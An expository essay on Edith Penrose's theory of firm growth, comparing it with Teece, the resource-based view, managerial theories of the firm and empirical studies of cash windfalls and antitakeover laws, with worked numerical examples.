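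The conclusion also blurs two explanations for Hercules's slow growth, inexperience and caution. Inexperience would have slowed the firm whatever its directors wanted, but they could have chosen to be less cautious. Penrose says that the problem of confidence is fundamentally one of building an experienced team, which makes caution look like a shortage of skill. Yet she has just said that a bolder firm could have bought its way in. If so, Hercules could have grown faster and its directors preferred not to. One company's history can't settle which explanation is right, particularly when the directors hardly changed. In 1950, 13 of the 15 had been with Hercules for at least 25 years.

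The company did not always respond to a surplus by expanding. According to *Hercules Inc*, the Second World War doubled the workforce, and the annual reports gave much space to plans for shrinking the company after the war. A generation earlier, by contrast, it had set up a department to find work for the surplus. *Hercules Inc* also reports that a president appointed in 1977 fired or retired 700 middle managers in his first year, which suggests that a firm can carry unused managers for a long time and then get rid of them instead of growing.

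### A case chosen by the theory's author

Penrose called the case an illustration of her argument, but scholars disagree about whether the theory or the case came first. Michie and Oughton say she used the case to develop the theory, and *Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm* goes further, claiming she wrote the book to make sense of what she saw at Hercules. Either way, we should expect the theory to fit the case, so the episodes that fit, such as lacquer and CMC, add little support for the theory.

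The facts that are awkward for Penrose's theory are stronger evidence, because she had no motive to invent them. One case is also enough to disprove a general claim. If she was right about the idle managers, firms do not always find uses for their managers' spare time, and a firm with plenty of it does not necessarily grow quickly.

We can't tell from this case how much Hercules would have grown without surplus resources. Its sister company, Atlas, offers a rough comparison. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Chemical Industry* notes that Atlas also became a diversified chemical manufacturer, as DuPont did. Penrose would expect this of firms that began with similar resources. But demand for chemicals was also growing quickly, and any explosives company was well placed to meet it. To separate the two explanations, we would need an explosives company that came out of the First World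 War without surplus resources.

Demand mattered later. Hercules' sales doubled between 1955 and 1963, and *Hercules Inc* attributes much of this to government contracts, including work on rocket fuels for missiles. An explosives firm was a natural supplier, which fits Penrose's point about the direction of growth, but the government's orders seem to have determined how fast Hercules grew.

Penrose also says that the same general pattern appears in any number of long-established, successful firms, but those are the firms that survived their experiments. Hercules could afford to lose money on pine stumps because it had a profitable explosives business, which, according to *Hercules Inc*, kept it stable through the Depression. A firm without such a business might have made the same investment for the same reasons and gone bankrupt before Penrose could visit it, as she visited Hercules in 1954.

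Penrose also doesn't ask why Hercules kept its surplus in 1919. The company could have sold the extra plants, let the staff go and paid the cash to its shareholders, but she doesn't say whether anyone there considered it.

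## Why a firm uses spare resources itself instead of selling them

Hercules could have sold or rented out its surplus in 1919 instead of looking for new products to make with it. The economist David Teece (1982), in *Towards An Economic Theory Of The Multiproduct Firm*, made this choice central to his explanation of why firms diversify. Like Penrose, he started from excess capacity. He argued that profit-seeking firms use it to make new products themselves because trading the services of specialized assets in a market costs too much. If trading were cheap, the owner of a spare resource could earn income from it without entering a new business.

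The soap maker could earn 2,000 a week by filling the 100 empty tonnes of its warehouse with candles. If it could let that space for the 20 a tonne it pays, it would earn the same amount, and its managers would not have to learn the candle trade. The newcomer to that trade, which lost money when it had to rent a whole warehouse, could then rent just 100 tonnes of space and break even. A good market for warehouse space would therefore remove the economy of growth, because every tonne of candles the soap maker stored would cost it 20 in lost rent, leaving it with no advantage over the newcomer.

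Now suppose the soap maker spends 500 a week on finding tenants, insuring their goods and arguing over damage. Letting the space brings in 1,500, so candles are the better choice by 500. The space is equally empty in both cases, so on Teece's account the firm expands because of that 500 difference.

### Why know-how is hard to sell

Teece was more concerned with know-how than with warehouses. In a 1980 article, he compared know-how to a public good because a firm can use it in many applications without using it up. An explosives company that licenses its method of making soluble nitrocellulose still has the method. Licensing therefore looks like the easiest way to earn money from spare know-how, so a firm that uses it to make lacquers itself must have a reason.

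One reason is that much know-how is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down. "Know-how is generally not embodied in blueprints alone," Teece wrote. A company that licenses a chemical process from another gets a description of the process but not the chemist who can tell from the look of a batch that it is about to go wrong. The owner could send the chemist along for a year, but it would then be selling the chemist's time too and couldn't use that time itself. Penrose had already written that experience can't be transmitted, and she used the point to explain why firms can't hire experienced managers ready-made. Teece's argument extends it to why firms can't easily sell experience either.

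Buyers also have trouble judging know-how before they have it. A lacquer maker won't pay much for a secret process without knowing what it is, and once the explosives company has explained it, the lacquer maker no longer needs to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Patents help because the owner can disclose the invention without losing it. Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006), in *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing*, describe two other solutions from the economic literature. An owner whose only protection is secrecy can threaten to tell the licensee's competitors if the licensee doesn't pay. An owner with patents can combine them with tacit know-how in one contract that both sides have reason to keep. They add that nobody knew how much these methods mattered in practice.

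The last difficulty is dependence on one partner. Suppose a licensee spends 100,000 on equipment that works only with the explosives company's process, expects to earn back exactly that sum, and could resell the equipment for 20,000. Once the licensee has installed the equipment, the explosives company could demand almost 80,000 more before the licensee would do better to close down. A careful licensee foresees this and asks for guarantees, which are expensive to write and enforce. The explosives company faces a similar risk if it has expanded its own plant to supply the licensee.

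Firms can still license some spare know-how. By the early 2000s, the chemical industry had an established market in processes for making polyethylene, with about 25 technologies on offer, and large producers such as Dow competed to license theirs. Patents cover much of this technology and there are many possible buyers, so the difficulties Teece described are milder there. His argument implies that a firm with spare patented know-how that many others could buy has less reason to expand than one whose know-how is mostly in its employees' heads.

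Teece amends Penrose's argument by considering what a firm could get for its unused services elsewhere. Penrose's own test for a new activity already requires comparing it with the alternatives, but she wrote little about those outside the firm. Arguably she didn't need to, because she cared most about the services of managers who know the firm, and hardly anyone else would want to buy those.

Renting out spare resources can also make a firm grow. Amazon and Microsoft had built large computer networks, and the engineering expertise to run them, for their main businesses. Levinthal and Wu (2024), in *Corporate Strategy*, observe that neither firm sold off part of this capability. Both entered a new business, cloud computing, in which they sell other companies access to it. This is in one sense renting, but serving thousands of customers takes software, sales staff and support, so the firms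 grew by doing it.

### From growth to lasting advantage

The difficulty of selling know-how also benefits a firm, because its rivals can't easily buy it. Strategy researchers developed this idea in the resource-based view. In a 1984 article, Birger Wernerfelt proposed analysing firms by their resources instead of their products. He still dealt with growth, asking how a firm should balance using its existing resources against developing new ones. By 1991, the focus had moved to how a firm keeps its advantage despite competition. Jay Barney argued that year, in what became the standard statement of the resource-based view, that the firm's resources must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and without close substitutes.

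Whether a firm can keep earning high profits and whether it will expand are separate questions. A family company with a famous liqueur recipe may earn high profits for a century from one distillery. Barney's conditions explain those profits, but not whether the family will ever make anything else. A haulage company with ordinary lorries and a few underworked managers has nothing Barney would count as a source of lasting advantage, but in Penrose's theory the managers' spare time gives it a reason to open a second depot.

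In 1992, Joseph Mahoney and Rajendran Pandian tried to consider both parts of the resource-based explanation of diversification, how much of a resource a firm has to spare and what kind of resource it is. Later researchers focused mostly on the second part, and many studied whether firms do better when they enter businesses related to their own.

Whether Penrose founded this school is disputed. Alan Rugman and Alain Verbeke argued in 2002 that strategy scholars had misread her. According to Kor and Mahoney, Rugman and Verbeke credited her with a theory of the best rate of growth, but found little in her book about how a firm protects an advantage from rivals or how particular uses of resources affect its profits. On this reading, the later school used her vocabulary for a different purpose from hers.

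Kor and Mahoney answered Rugman and Verbeke with passages from Penrose's book. They quote her remark that a firm that expands into a market where others are already established does so because it believes it has "some competitive advantage" there. They cite her pages on what protects established firms, including large capital requirements, brand loyalty and good arrangements with distributors. They also find several reasons in the book why rivals can't copy a successful firm, such as the knowledge its managers gain from working together and the way its past resources shape what it can learn next. They ask what Rugman and Verbeke's "optimal growth" is optimal for, and their answer is profit. Andy Lockett and Steve Thompson, writing in the same journal issue, also thought Penrose's contribution went well beyond growth.

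The quotations show that Penrose thought about competitive advantage, but they are weaker evidence that she was trying to explain how it lasts. In one passage, she says that even a firm with a revolutionary, patented innovation must expect rivals to overtake it in time unless it keeps developing its advantage. That is a warning against relying on a resource because it is hard to copy. Kor and Mahoney concede that she did not hold a strict profit-maximizing view. It seems fairest to say that Penrose supplied many of the school's ideas but not its main question. Both sides can be right, because Kor and Mahoney's strongest evidence is about her influence, since Teece and Wernerfelt both built on her work, while Rugman and Verbeke's complaint is largely about her intention.

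### Resources that can be used twice

In the passage about patents, Penrose also raised a question that the resource-based school tended to neglect. She wrote that a firm entering a new field must ask whether it has enough resources to keep up with competitors in its existing fields as well as in the new one. This question matters for managers, whose time is limited, but not for a formula, which works just as well in two factories as in one.

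Levinthal and Wu (2010), in *Opportunity Costs and Non-Scale Free Capabilities*, built a model on this difference. They call a capability *scale-free* if using it in one place takes nothing away from its use elsewhere, as with a brand name, a patent or a computer program. Other capabilities are rival, because a firm has to divide them among its activities. An auditor can't check two companies' books at the same time, and a team of engineers or a board of directors also has to divide its time among tasks.

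In the model, a firm's cost of making one unit for a given market is

cost per unit = r / (α × t × T)

Here r is the price of capital, α is the strength of the firm's reusable capability, T is its total stock of rival capability, and t is the share of that stock it gives to this market. If the firm gives a market half its managers' attention instead of all of it, its cost per unit there doubles. Suppose a soap maker has a good formula that works equally well for candles, although the original model allows a capability to be less effective in the new market. Its cost is 10 a crate when all its managers' attention goes to one product, and either product sells for 40 a crate, a price set by its nearest competitor's costs. The managers divide their attention to minimize total costs.

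| Crates sold per week | Attention on soap | Cost per crate of soap | Cost per crate of candles | Weekly profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 soap | All | 10 | – | 3,000 | 75% |
| 100 soap, 25 candles | 67% | 15 | 30 | 2,750 | 55% |
| 100 soap, 100 candles | 50% | 20 | 20 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 36 soap | All | 10 | – | 1,080 | 75% |
| 36 soap, 25 candles | 55% | 18.3 | 22 | 1,230 | 50% |

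Managers who attend to candles have less attention for soap, so entering the candle market reduces the profit on soap. The formula leaves this out. On its own, it implies that every crate of candles adds 30 to profit and that the firm should enter the candle market however small that market is. When the firm can sell only 25 crates of candles, they earn 250 and look like a success in the accounts, but the profit on soap falls by 500. When it can sell 100 crates, candles earn 2,000 and soap loses 1,000, so entry is worthwhile. With these numbers, the firm should enter only if the candle market is more than four-ninths the size of the soap market.

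The last two rows show what happens when people buy less soap. The candle market is still only 25 crates, and the managers have the same ability and hours as before, but the firm should now make candles because its managers' attention is worth less in soap. Levinthal and Wu think Penrose paid too little attention to this. In her account, firms have spare capacity mainly because equipment comes in large units and managers learn to handle more. Levinthal and Wu add that capacity can also become free when the old market stops growing. They cite the business historian Alfred Chandler, who linked the spread of diversification in American industry to declining markets in the late 1920s and the 1930s. Firms like DuPont had built up staff and plant for markets that had stopped growing, and were under great pressure to find new ones.

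The table also shows total profit rising while profit as a share of sales falls. The diversified firm in the model is maximizing total profit, though a researcher who saw only the margins might conclude that it was badly run or that its managers were building an empire. A more capable firm in the model can also have lower margins than a less capable competitor, because the more capable firm diversifies first. A firm with very little rival capability either stays in the old market or moves entirely to the new one, because it has too little attention to divide.

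### Is managers' spare time nearly free?

Penrose's case for economies of growth is strongest when an expansion uses services that would otherwise go to waste. Levinthal and Wu consider this an extreme case. They point out that people's time is usually fully allocated, so the firm has to consider what its sales force or product developers would have done instead of working on the expansion.

However, the model can't show how often managers have hours with no use, because it assumes that more attention always lowers costs, so an hour spent on soap is never wasted. Penrose's account of the receding managerial limit depends on the opposite assumption, that once a business runs smoothly, further supervision adds little. The model also assumes that a 100-crate business takes no more attention to run than a 25-crate one, and it keeps the stock of managerial capability fixed. It therefore leaves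 out the learning through which Penrose's firm gains managerial capacity. When a manager learns to do the job faster, the hours freed are still worth something in the old business, but often less than before.

Levinthal and Wu cite two studies in which firms' existing businesses suffered when the firms entered new ones. Antoinette Schoar found in 2002 that when a firm diversified by buying a plant in a new industry, the productivity of its existing plants fell, while that of the plant it bought rose. Peter Roberts and Susan McEvily found that drug companies that entered a new product market did less well in the markets they were already in. These findings count against the idea that managers can use their spare time to expand a firm with almost no loss to its existing businesses. They don't refute Penrose, who expected planning an expansion to take up experienced managers' time and expected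 that time to come free again later. A loss that lasted long after the new business had settled down would be evidence against her theory.

### Moving resources between businesses

A firm with several businesses can also move people and equipment from one to another. Strategy researchers call this resource redeployment. It differs from the diversification Teece described, in which the same know-how serves two products at the same time.

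Levinthal and Wu compare the value of a resource in three uses. A firm should leave the resource where it is if its present use is worth most. It should move the resource to another of its own businesses if the value there, less the cost of adjusting, is highest. It should release the resource to another firm if the value there is highest after subtracting both the cost of adjusting and the transaction costs.

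Suppose the explosives company's chemist is worth 60,000 a year to it testing powder. The chemist would be worth 90,000 if the company started its own lacquer business, or 80,000 after the 10,000 cost of the change. An outside lacquer maker would get 100,000 of value from the chemist, but settling in would cost 15,000 and arranging the deal another 20,000, leaving 65,000. The company therefore does better to go into lacquers itself. Without the 20,000 of transaction costs, the outside offer would be worth 85,000, and the company would do better to let the chemist go. This is Teece's case, in which expansion depends on the market working badly.

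But the chemist may also know things that are useful only in this company, such as how its nitrocellulose behaves or whom to ask when a batch fails. An outside lacquer maker gets no benefit from that knowledge, so the chemist might be worth only 80,000 there, or 65,000 after subtracting the cost of settling in. The company should then keep the chemist even if arranging a deal costs nothing. Levinthal and Wu argue that such cases are common. The next best use of money, electricity or unskilled labour is almost certainly in another firm, because there are so many of them, but people who have learned how one organization works often have their next best use in another part of it.

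This seriously qualifies the view that unused services lead to expansion only where the market for them fails. It also brings the argument back towards Penrose, who thought the most important services were those people acquire by working in a particular firm. The 2025 manuscript *Resource Redeployment and the Pursuit of the New Best Use* is less convincing when it describes her theory. It treats her unused resources as having a *shadow price* of zero, meaning that the firm would gain nothing from having more of them. That fits the chemist who has two idle days, but not the chemist who tests powder all week and could be developing lacquers, because the firm would gain from having more of that chemist's time.

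The ability to move resources can also encourage expansion, because a firm loses less from a failed business if it can put the staff and machines back to work elsewhere. *Entry, Exit and the Potential for Resource Redeployment* concludes that managers should take more risks in businesses related to their existing ones, where withdrawing costs little, and be more careful where it costs more. A firm with spare resources that it can reuse elsewhere would therefore spend less to enter a new business and lose less if it had to leave.

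*Identifying internal markets for resource redeployment* (Dickler and Folta, 2020) provides evidence that firms do use this flexibility. It compared businesses inside larger firms with similar single-business firms in the same industry. On average, those inside larger firms expanded their revenue 12% more aggressively and cut it back 37% more aggressively. Because the study measured revenue, it is only indirect evidence that people or machines moved. The larger difference in contraction fits poorly with the view that flexibility is mainly a reason to grow.

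Firms also sometimes use resources to defend an existing business rather than enter the most promising new field. *Product-market competition and resource redeployment in multi-business firms* (2020) examines how firms responded when import tariff cuts exposed one of their businesses to more foreign competition. They tended to move resources into that business from those the cuts didn't affect. This was associated with better performance, though the study did not establish that it caused the improvement. The pattern suggests that defending an old business competes with expansion for the same resources.

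Selling remains a common alternative. A Strategic Management Society press release on research by Timo Sohl and Timothy Folta cites a 2017 survey in which 70% of corporate executives expected to sell at least one business within two years. The press release adds that parent firms tend to sell the businesses least related to their core. *Resource Redeployment and Divestiture as Strategic Alternatives* argues that studies can mislead if they look only at firms that reuse their resources or only at firms that sell. In its formal model, the choice depends on time, on how well the businesses are doing and on the cost of each option.

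Even when a better use exists inside the firm, its managers may not find it. An oil company can compare two drilling sites by their geology and two filling stations by their sales, but to compare a drilling site with a filling station it has to rely on financial forecasts, which are partly guesswork. Levinthal and Wu think this makes the most versatile resources the hardest to place well. Managers who do see a better use may also lack the authority to move the resources. If a car maker's engineers would be more useful in electric vehicles than in combustion engines, the chief executive may be the only person in charge of both divisions. A formal model published in 2026 suggests that whether headquarters should make such decisions depends partly on how much returns differ between the businesses and how closely related the businesses are.

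Lindlbauer, Kor and Singh (2025), in *Unpacking the inertia in resource allocation adjustments of multi-business firms*, found that firms with businesses in several unrelated industries adjusted their allocation of resources less than they should have. They attribute this to the amount of information headquarters has to handle and to its distance from the businesses. The firms with the widest choice of places to use a spare resource are therefore apparently among the slowest to move it.

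## What managers do with a surplus: expand, or take it easy

Managers may also be slow to move spare resources because they are comfortable with things as they are, or because they prefer a use that makes the firm larger but not more profitable. From the late 1950s, several economists built theories of the firm on such preferences, and they disagreed about whether a surplus makes a firm grow.

The theories concern companies whose managers own little of what they run. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the company. An executive who owns 1% of the shares and spends 1 million of the company's money on a project that earns nothing loses only 10,000 personally, and may enjoy running the project.

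### Managers who like size

William Baumol argued in 1959 that the managers of large firms aim for the highest sales that still leave enough profit to keep shareholders content. Suppose the soap maker can sell 40 crates a week at 60 each, has to cut its price by 1 for each extra crate, and pays 20 to make one. Its profit is highest, at 1,600 a week, when it sells 40 crates. If shareholders will accept a profit of 1,575, managers who care about sales will sell 45 crates at 55, which raises weekly sales from 2,400 to 2,475.

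Suppose the firm now rents out its empty warehouse for 75 a week. Managers who want profit go on selling 40 crates and pass the rent to shareholders. Baumol's managers cut the price to 50 and sell 50 crates. Soap then earns only 1,500, but the rent brings the total back to 1,575, so shareholders don't object. The rent pays for growth in a product that doesn't use the warehouse, whereas in Teece's account renting out the warehouse was the alternative to growing.

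In *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), Robin Marris made growth, rather than sales, the managers' goal. He thought managers like growth because it brings them pay, status and security, but they fear takeover. Faster growth lowers dividends at first, because the firm keeps more of its profit to pay for new plant. The firm also earns less on its assets, because it has to enter less promising markets, advertise more and, as Penrose had said, stretch its managers. Up to a point, the prospect of larger dividends later makes up for this to shareholders. Beyond that point the share price falls, and a buyer can profit by taking over the firm and slowing its growth.

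A simple formula shows the trade-off:

value of the shares per unit of assets = (p − g) / (r − g)

Here p is profit as a share of assets, g is the growth rate and r is the return shareholders want. The top line is the dividend. In this invented example, a firm has assets of 100, shareholders want 10%, and profit falls faster and faster as the growth rate rises.

| Growth a year | Profit | Kept to pay for growth | Dividends | Value of the shares |
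|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 14 | 140 |
| 2% | 13.6 | 2 | 11.6 | 145 |
| 4% | 12.4 | 4 | 8.4 | 140 |
| 6% | 10.4 | 6 | 4.4 | 110 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 7 | 2.1 | 70 |

Shareholders would choose growth of about 2%. Suppose a takeover costs the buyer 35 in fees and disruption. A buyer who can raise the value of the shares to 145 profits only if they are currently worth less than 110, so the managers can safely grow the firm at 6%. If a new law raises the cost of a takeover to 75, they can grow it at 7%. In Marris's model, managers therefore grow their firms faster when takeovers become harder, a prediction researchers could later check.

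In 1964 Oliver Williamson, who later became the leading theorist of transaction costs, argued that managers like to spend money on staff under them, perquisites such as good offices, and some investments they can choose themselves. If so, a surplus adds staff and comforts, and the firm may never use it to enter a new market.

In a 1986 article, Michael Jensen defined *free cash flow* as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to have this cash, but managers would like to keep it, since paying it out leaves them with less to control and sends them back to investors the next time they need money. Jensen recommended debt as a remedy because a firm can skip a dividend but not an interest payment. His main example was the American oil industry, where companies with far more cash than good drilling prospects bought retailing and office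 equipment businesses that their experience in oil did little to help them run.

### Managers who like ease

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks suggested that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A manager who wants a quiet life responds to a surplus by doing less, since opening and closing plants are both hard work.

Cyert and March also thought that a firm may use up its surplus without growing, even if its managers aren't lazy. They described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things and never fully settle their differences. When the firm takes in more than it needs to keep them all in the coalition, the excess is slack. "Success tends to breed slack," they wrote, in a passage quoted in Pitelis's *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (2007).

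Suppose the soap maker needs 50,000 a week to keep everybody on board and takes in 60,000. The foreman wants another assistant, the salesmen want a looser expense account, and the workers want a raise. In a good year the firm can give something to each of them, so it doesn't have to choose. If income then drops to 52,000, the firm can withdraw these extras without losing anyone it needs. It has this slack to draw on in a bad year only because it did not commit all of its surplus to expansion in good ones.

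Cyert and March did describe one way that slack can lead to growth. A firm with money to spare may fund a new product because one department badly wants it, even if it would have refused in a lean year. They had first expected unsuccessful firms to innovate more, since problems prompt people to look for solutions. The evidence at the time did not support this, and slack helped explain why successful firms innovated too.

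### How these predictions differ from Penrose's

By a surplus, Penrose meant unused services, while Baumol and Jensen meant money. She would not expect a cash windfall to change an established firm much, because she thought money seldom limits its growth.

| View | What managers do with a surplus | What they do when takeovers become harder |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Look for profitable activities that use the spare time and skills | Nothing different, unless they become less enterprising |
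| Baumol, Marris | Expand beyond what is best for shareholders | Expand more |
| Williamson | Add staff, perquisites and favourite projects | Add more of them |
| Jensen | Keep the cash and spend it on poor projects | Spend more on poor projects |
| Cyert and March | Let members of the firm absorb most of it | Let them absorb more |
| Hicks | Avoid hard decisions | Avoid more of them |

Penrose's theory also differs on the direction of growth from theories in which managers want size. Her firm enters fields that suit its resources, whereas a manager who wants growth can buy any business that is for sale.

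### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

In an ideal test, a firm would receive a large sum of money and nothing else about it would change. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came close by studying lawsuits. They searched newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost awards. They dropped the losers, cases that might have affected the firm's prospects (for instance, because it still made the product in dispute), and cases with small sums or incomplete records, which left eleven firms.

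The awards were large. The median firm's award, after tax and legal fees, was 22% of its total assets. Most of the firms were in poor shape. The stock market valued the median firm at about half the book value of its assets, compared with 1.4 times for the slow-growing firm in the Marris example. Investors apparently saw little point in these firms expanding.

Managers serving their shareholders would have paid most of the money to shareholders and lenders. The median firm did not raise its dividends, and three years later its long-term debt was 46% higher than before the award. Firms bought back some shares, but mostly from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Over the same period, the top three executives of the median firm received extra cash pay equal to 16% of the award. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried cite this study among the evidence that some executive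 pay reflects managers' power rather than efficient incentives.

Managers also bought other businesses. The median firm spent only about 6% of its award on extra investment in plant, but its acquisitions over the following years added up to roughly the whole award. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought three businesses, including oil wells and a credit collection business, and sold all but the oil wells within two years. UNC, a uranium company, went into pilot training and turbine repairs, and Berkey, a photographic firm, went into sales promotion.

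Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers mainly wanted their firms to survive as independent companies with themselves in charge. A firm with a pile of cash attracts buyers, and its managers can deter them by spending the cash on a collection of odd businesses. Three firms made no significant acquisitions, and other companies bought all three within three years.

Penrose's theory can explain some of this. DASA had stopped making its old products, so its managers presumably had time to spare, and she would expect them to look for something to do. But her theory predicts that they would choose work related to what they knew, and oil wells have little to do with telephones. The healthier firms fit the theory better, since nearly all of them bought companies in their existing lines of business. Blanchard and colleagues thought that even these purchases served growth more than profit,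 because the stock market valued the firms so low.

The study covers only eleven firms and has no comparison group of similar firms that won nothing. Many of the winners had also been buying companies before their awards. Acquisitions, relative to the firm's assets, rose at six of the eleven firms after the award and fell at four, so the total overstates what the money caused. The estimate of the damage also depends heavily on the measure used. On one measure, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than if it had put its investment money in the bank at 10%, but on another the loss was close to zero.

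Later research on cash has mostly dealt with ordinary cash flow. Chang, Opie and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Corporate Uses of Cash Flow*, followed firms over three decades and found that those with more cash coming in still invest more. According to a 2012 summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, Sudipto Dasgupta, Thomas Noe and Zhen Wang found that firms first use extra cash to cut debt and build up reserves, and invest more only later. That looks more prudent than the behaviour of the eleven lawsuit winners. Almeida and Campello, using data for 1971 to 2019, confirmed an earlier finding that firms that have trouble raising money save part of their extra cash, while other firms don't. Keeping cash can therefore be sensible and need not mean that managers are building an empire. These studies don't settle what the lawsuit winners were doing, though, because ordinary cash flow tends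 to rise when a firm's prospects improve.

### Firms shielded from takeover

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied managers who gained freedom instead of money. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Raiders often borrowed heavily to buy a company, then repaid the loans by selling parts of it. The laws barred such sales for three to five years unless the board had agreed beforehand.

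Each law covered every firm incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever the firm's plants were, so the study could compare plants in the same state whose owners were and were not covered. For example, one New York plant might belong to a firm incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and another to a firm incorporated in California, which passed none. Both plants face the same local economy, so if they begin to differ after 1988, the law is a likely cause. Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons using census records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, more than 220,000 plant-years.

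The protected managers opened or bought fewer plants, whereas Marris's theory predicts that they would have expanded. In an average year, 6.5% of plants were new to their firms, and the laws cut this share by about 2 percentage points, or by 1 point on another statistical method. The share of plants that firms closed or sold, normally about 9% a year, also fell by about 2 points. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the study found no significant change in the number of plants, capital, employment or output. The estimates don't rule out a small change, since the employment estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4% either way. But managers who wanted to grow would be unlikely to open fewer plants.

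Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for office staff, which may have made managers' lives easier. The plants' productivity fell relative to others in their industry. Return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, but most of that drop disappears once the calculation allows large and small plants to have good and bad years at different times. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the quiet life describes the average manager better than empire building does.

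The one exception they found was employment in head offices and other support offices, which rose by about 8 to 11%. They grouped Williamson with the theorists of empire building, whose predictions failed. But more and better-paid office staff is almost exactly what the managers in his theory want, so his theory did better than Marris's.

Penrose's theory has trouble explaining this result. The laws didn't change what anyone in these firms could do, so unused services can't explain why the firms opened fewer plants. Penrose would have to say that the managers became less enterprising. That is plausible, but it would mean that enterprise depends on how much pressure managers are under, whereas she treated it as a quality of the managers themselves.

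It is unclear how much the laws protected managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan report one study in which takeover attempts rose about 48% less in states with such laws, and another that found little effect on takeovers. In 2018 Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry re-examined nine studies that relied on state antitakeover laws, and the conclusions changed substantially once they allowed for court rulings, other laws and the defences firms already had. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, however, found in 2010 that wages and overheads rose after the laws passed in industries with little competition, and only there. This suggests that competition keeps managers from taking it easy even where such laws apply.

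In one of the two main studies, managers with new money expanded, while in the other, managers with new protection from takeovers did not. The wish to stay in charge could explain both of these seemingly contradictory results. Most of the companies that won money in lawsuits were weak, and buying other businesses made them harder to take over or break up. Managers covered by an antitakeover law already had that protection and could avoid the effort of expanding. Neither study was designed to test this explanation, and their samples differ a great deal. If it is right, managers' decisions to expand or stand still need not reflect a taste for size or idleness. It would not settle whether a firm needs any of these motives to grow.

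### Joining Penrose with Cyert and March

Penrose published her theory within four years of Cyert and March's, and both theories put spare resources near the centre. Pitelis was surprised that nobody had remarked on this, and tried to combine the two theories.

Cyert and March explain how slack allows a firm to try new things but not why it would want to, since a department with money to spare could as easily ask for better offices. Penrose gives a reason: an enterprising firm wants profit, and the services it already pays for look almost free. She also allowed for other motives, including "the mere love of the game". In her theory, though, everyone in the firm works toward the same goals, and Pitelis calls this total absence of conflict "almost paradoxical". When there is conflict, the firm may spend its spare resources on settling disputes. Pitelis adds that conflict can also lead to new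 ideas, for instance when managers look for machines that need fewer workers.

Pitelis expects the surplus to go into new products when people inside the firm broadly agree and competition is strong, and into settling their disputes when they are at odds and competition is weak. Giroud and Mueller's results fit this fairly well, since protected managers paid higher wages only where competition was weak.

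When both kinds of pressure are strong, a surplus may do harm. Pitelis gives the example of General Motors in 2006, which was losing ground to its rivals and negotiating with a powerful union while holding a lot of cash. The workers wanted the company to spend the cash on them, which made an agreement harder to reach.

Pitelis also sorts firms by their current success and their productive opportunity. A successful firm innovates if its prospects are bright. If they are dim, it defends its market or spends the surplus on keeping people happy. An unsuccessful firm concentrates on growth if its prospects are bright and probably closes if they are dim. He illustrates the scheme with well-known companies, but he chose them to fit it, and he admits that conflict and productive opportunity are hard to measure. Until someone measures them in advance, one can fit the scheme to most firms' histories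 after the fact.

The lawsuit winners are a harder test of Pitelis's scheme, because he did not choose them. Several were unsuccessful firms with dim prospects, which according to him should have been closing. They did shut down much of their old operations, but their managers then used the award money to buy new ones.

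## Do firms with spare resources grow, and in which direction?

Several of the firms that won lawsuits expanded, but into businesses unrelated to their old ones. Penrose thought that enterprising firms with unused services would grow, and that they would grow into fields where those services were useful. A firm can grow without entering such fields, so the two claims need separate tests. Researchers have had more success testing the direction of growth, because it is much easier to see which industry a firm enters than what its people could be doing but aren't.

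### Measuring what a firm does not use

A company's accounts don't show that a chemist has two free days a week, or that a fully occupied chemist could be developing lacquers instead. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of spare resources, but each of these can be high for other reasons.

| Stand-in | What it may reveal | Why else it could be high |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and other liquid funds | Money with no planned use | Strong recent sales, or saving for a plant the firm has already decided to build |
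| Staff per unit of sales | People without enough to do | Hiring ahead of expected orders |
| Research spending | Technical knowledge with many possible uses | Promising products already in development |

Suppose explosives companies normally employ 10 people per million of sales. One company has 100 staff, and its sales have just fallen from 10 million to 8 million. Another has sales of 10 million and 125 staff, because it has hired 25 people for a big contract that starts next year. Both now employ 12.5 people per million of sales, so a study would record the same amount of slack in each. The second company will grow next year, but its extra staff did not prompt it to seek the contract. If a sample contains many companies like this, spare staff will seem to cause growth when good prospects caused both.

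The timing of measurement can make spare resources appear to hold back growth. A growing firm uses up its spare resources, so in any one year the fastest growers may have the least to spare. Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd (2011) point out in *Swinging a Double-Edged Sword* that a study measuring slack and growth at the same time would find a negative relationship for this reason alone. Studies therefore need to measure slack first and growth afterwards.

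Even a well-timed study will miss the unused abilities of busy staff, though research spending may reflect some of those abilities. Penrose admitted that her theory was complicated to test.

### Resources with many uses

Nason and Wiklund (2018), in *An Assessment of Resource-Based Theorizing on Firm Growth*, avoided part of this problem by asking what kind of resources a firm has instead of how much of them is idle. Penrose's theory implies that *versatile* resources, which can yield many different services, should help a firm grow. Barney's version of the resource-based view emphasizes resources that are valuable, rare and hard to copy or replace. Many growth studies had treated these as the same idea, and Nason and Wiklund tested them against each other.

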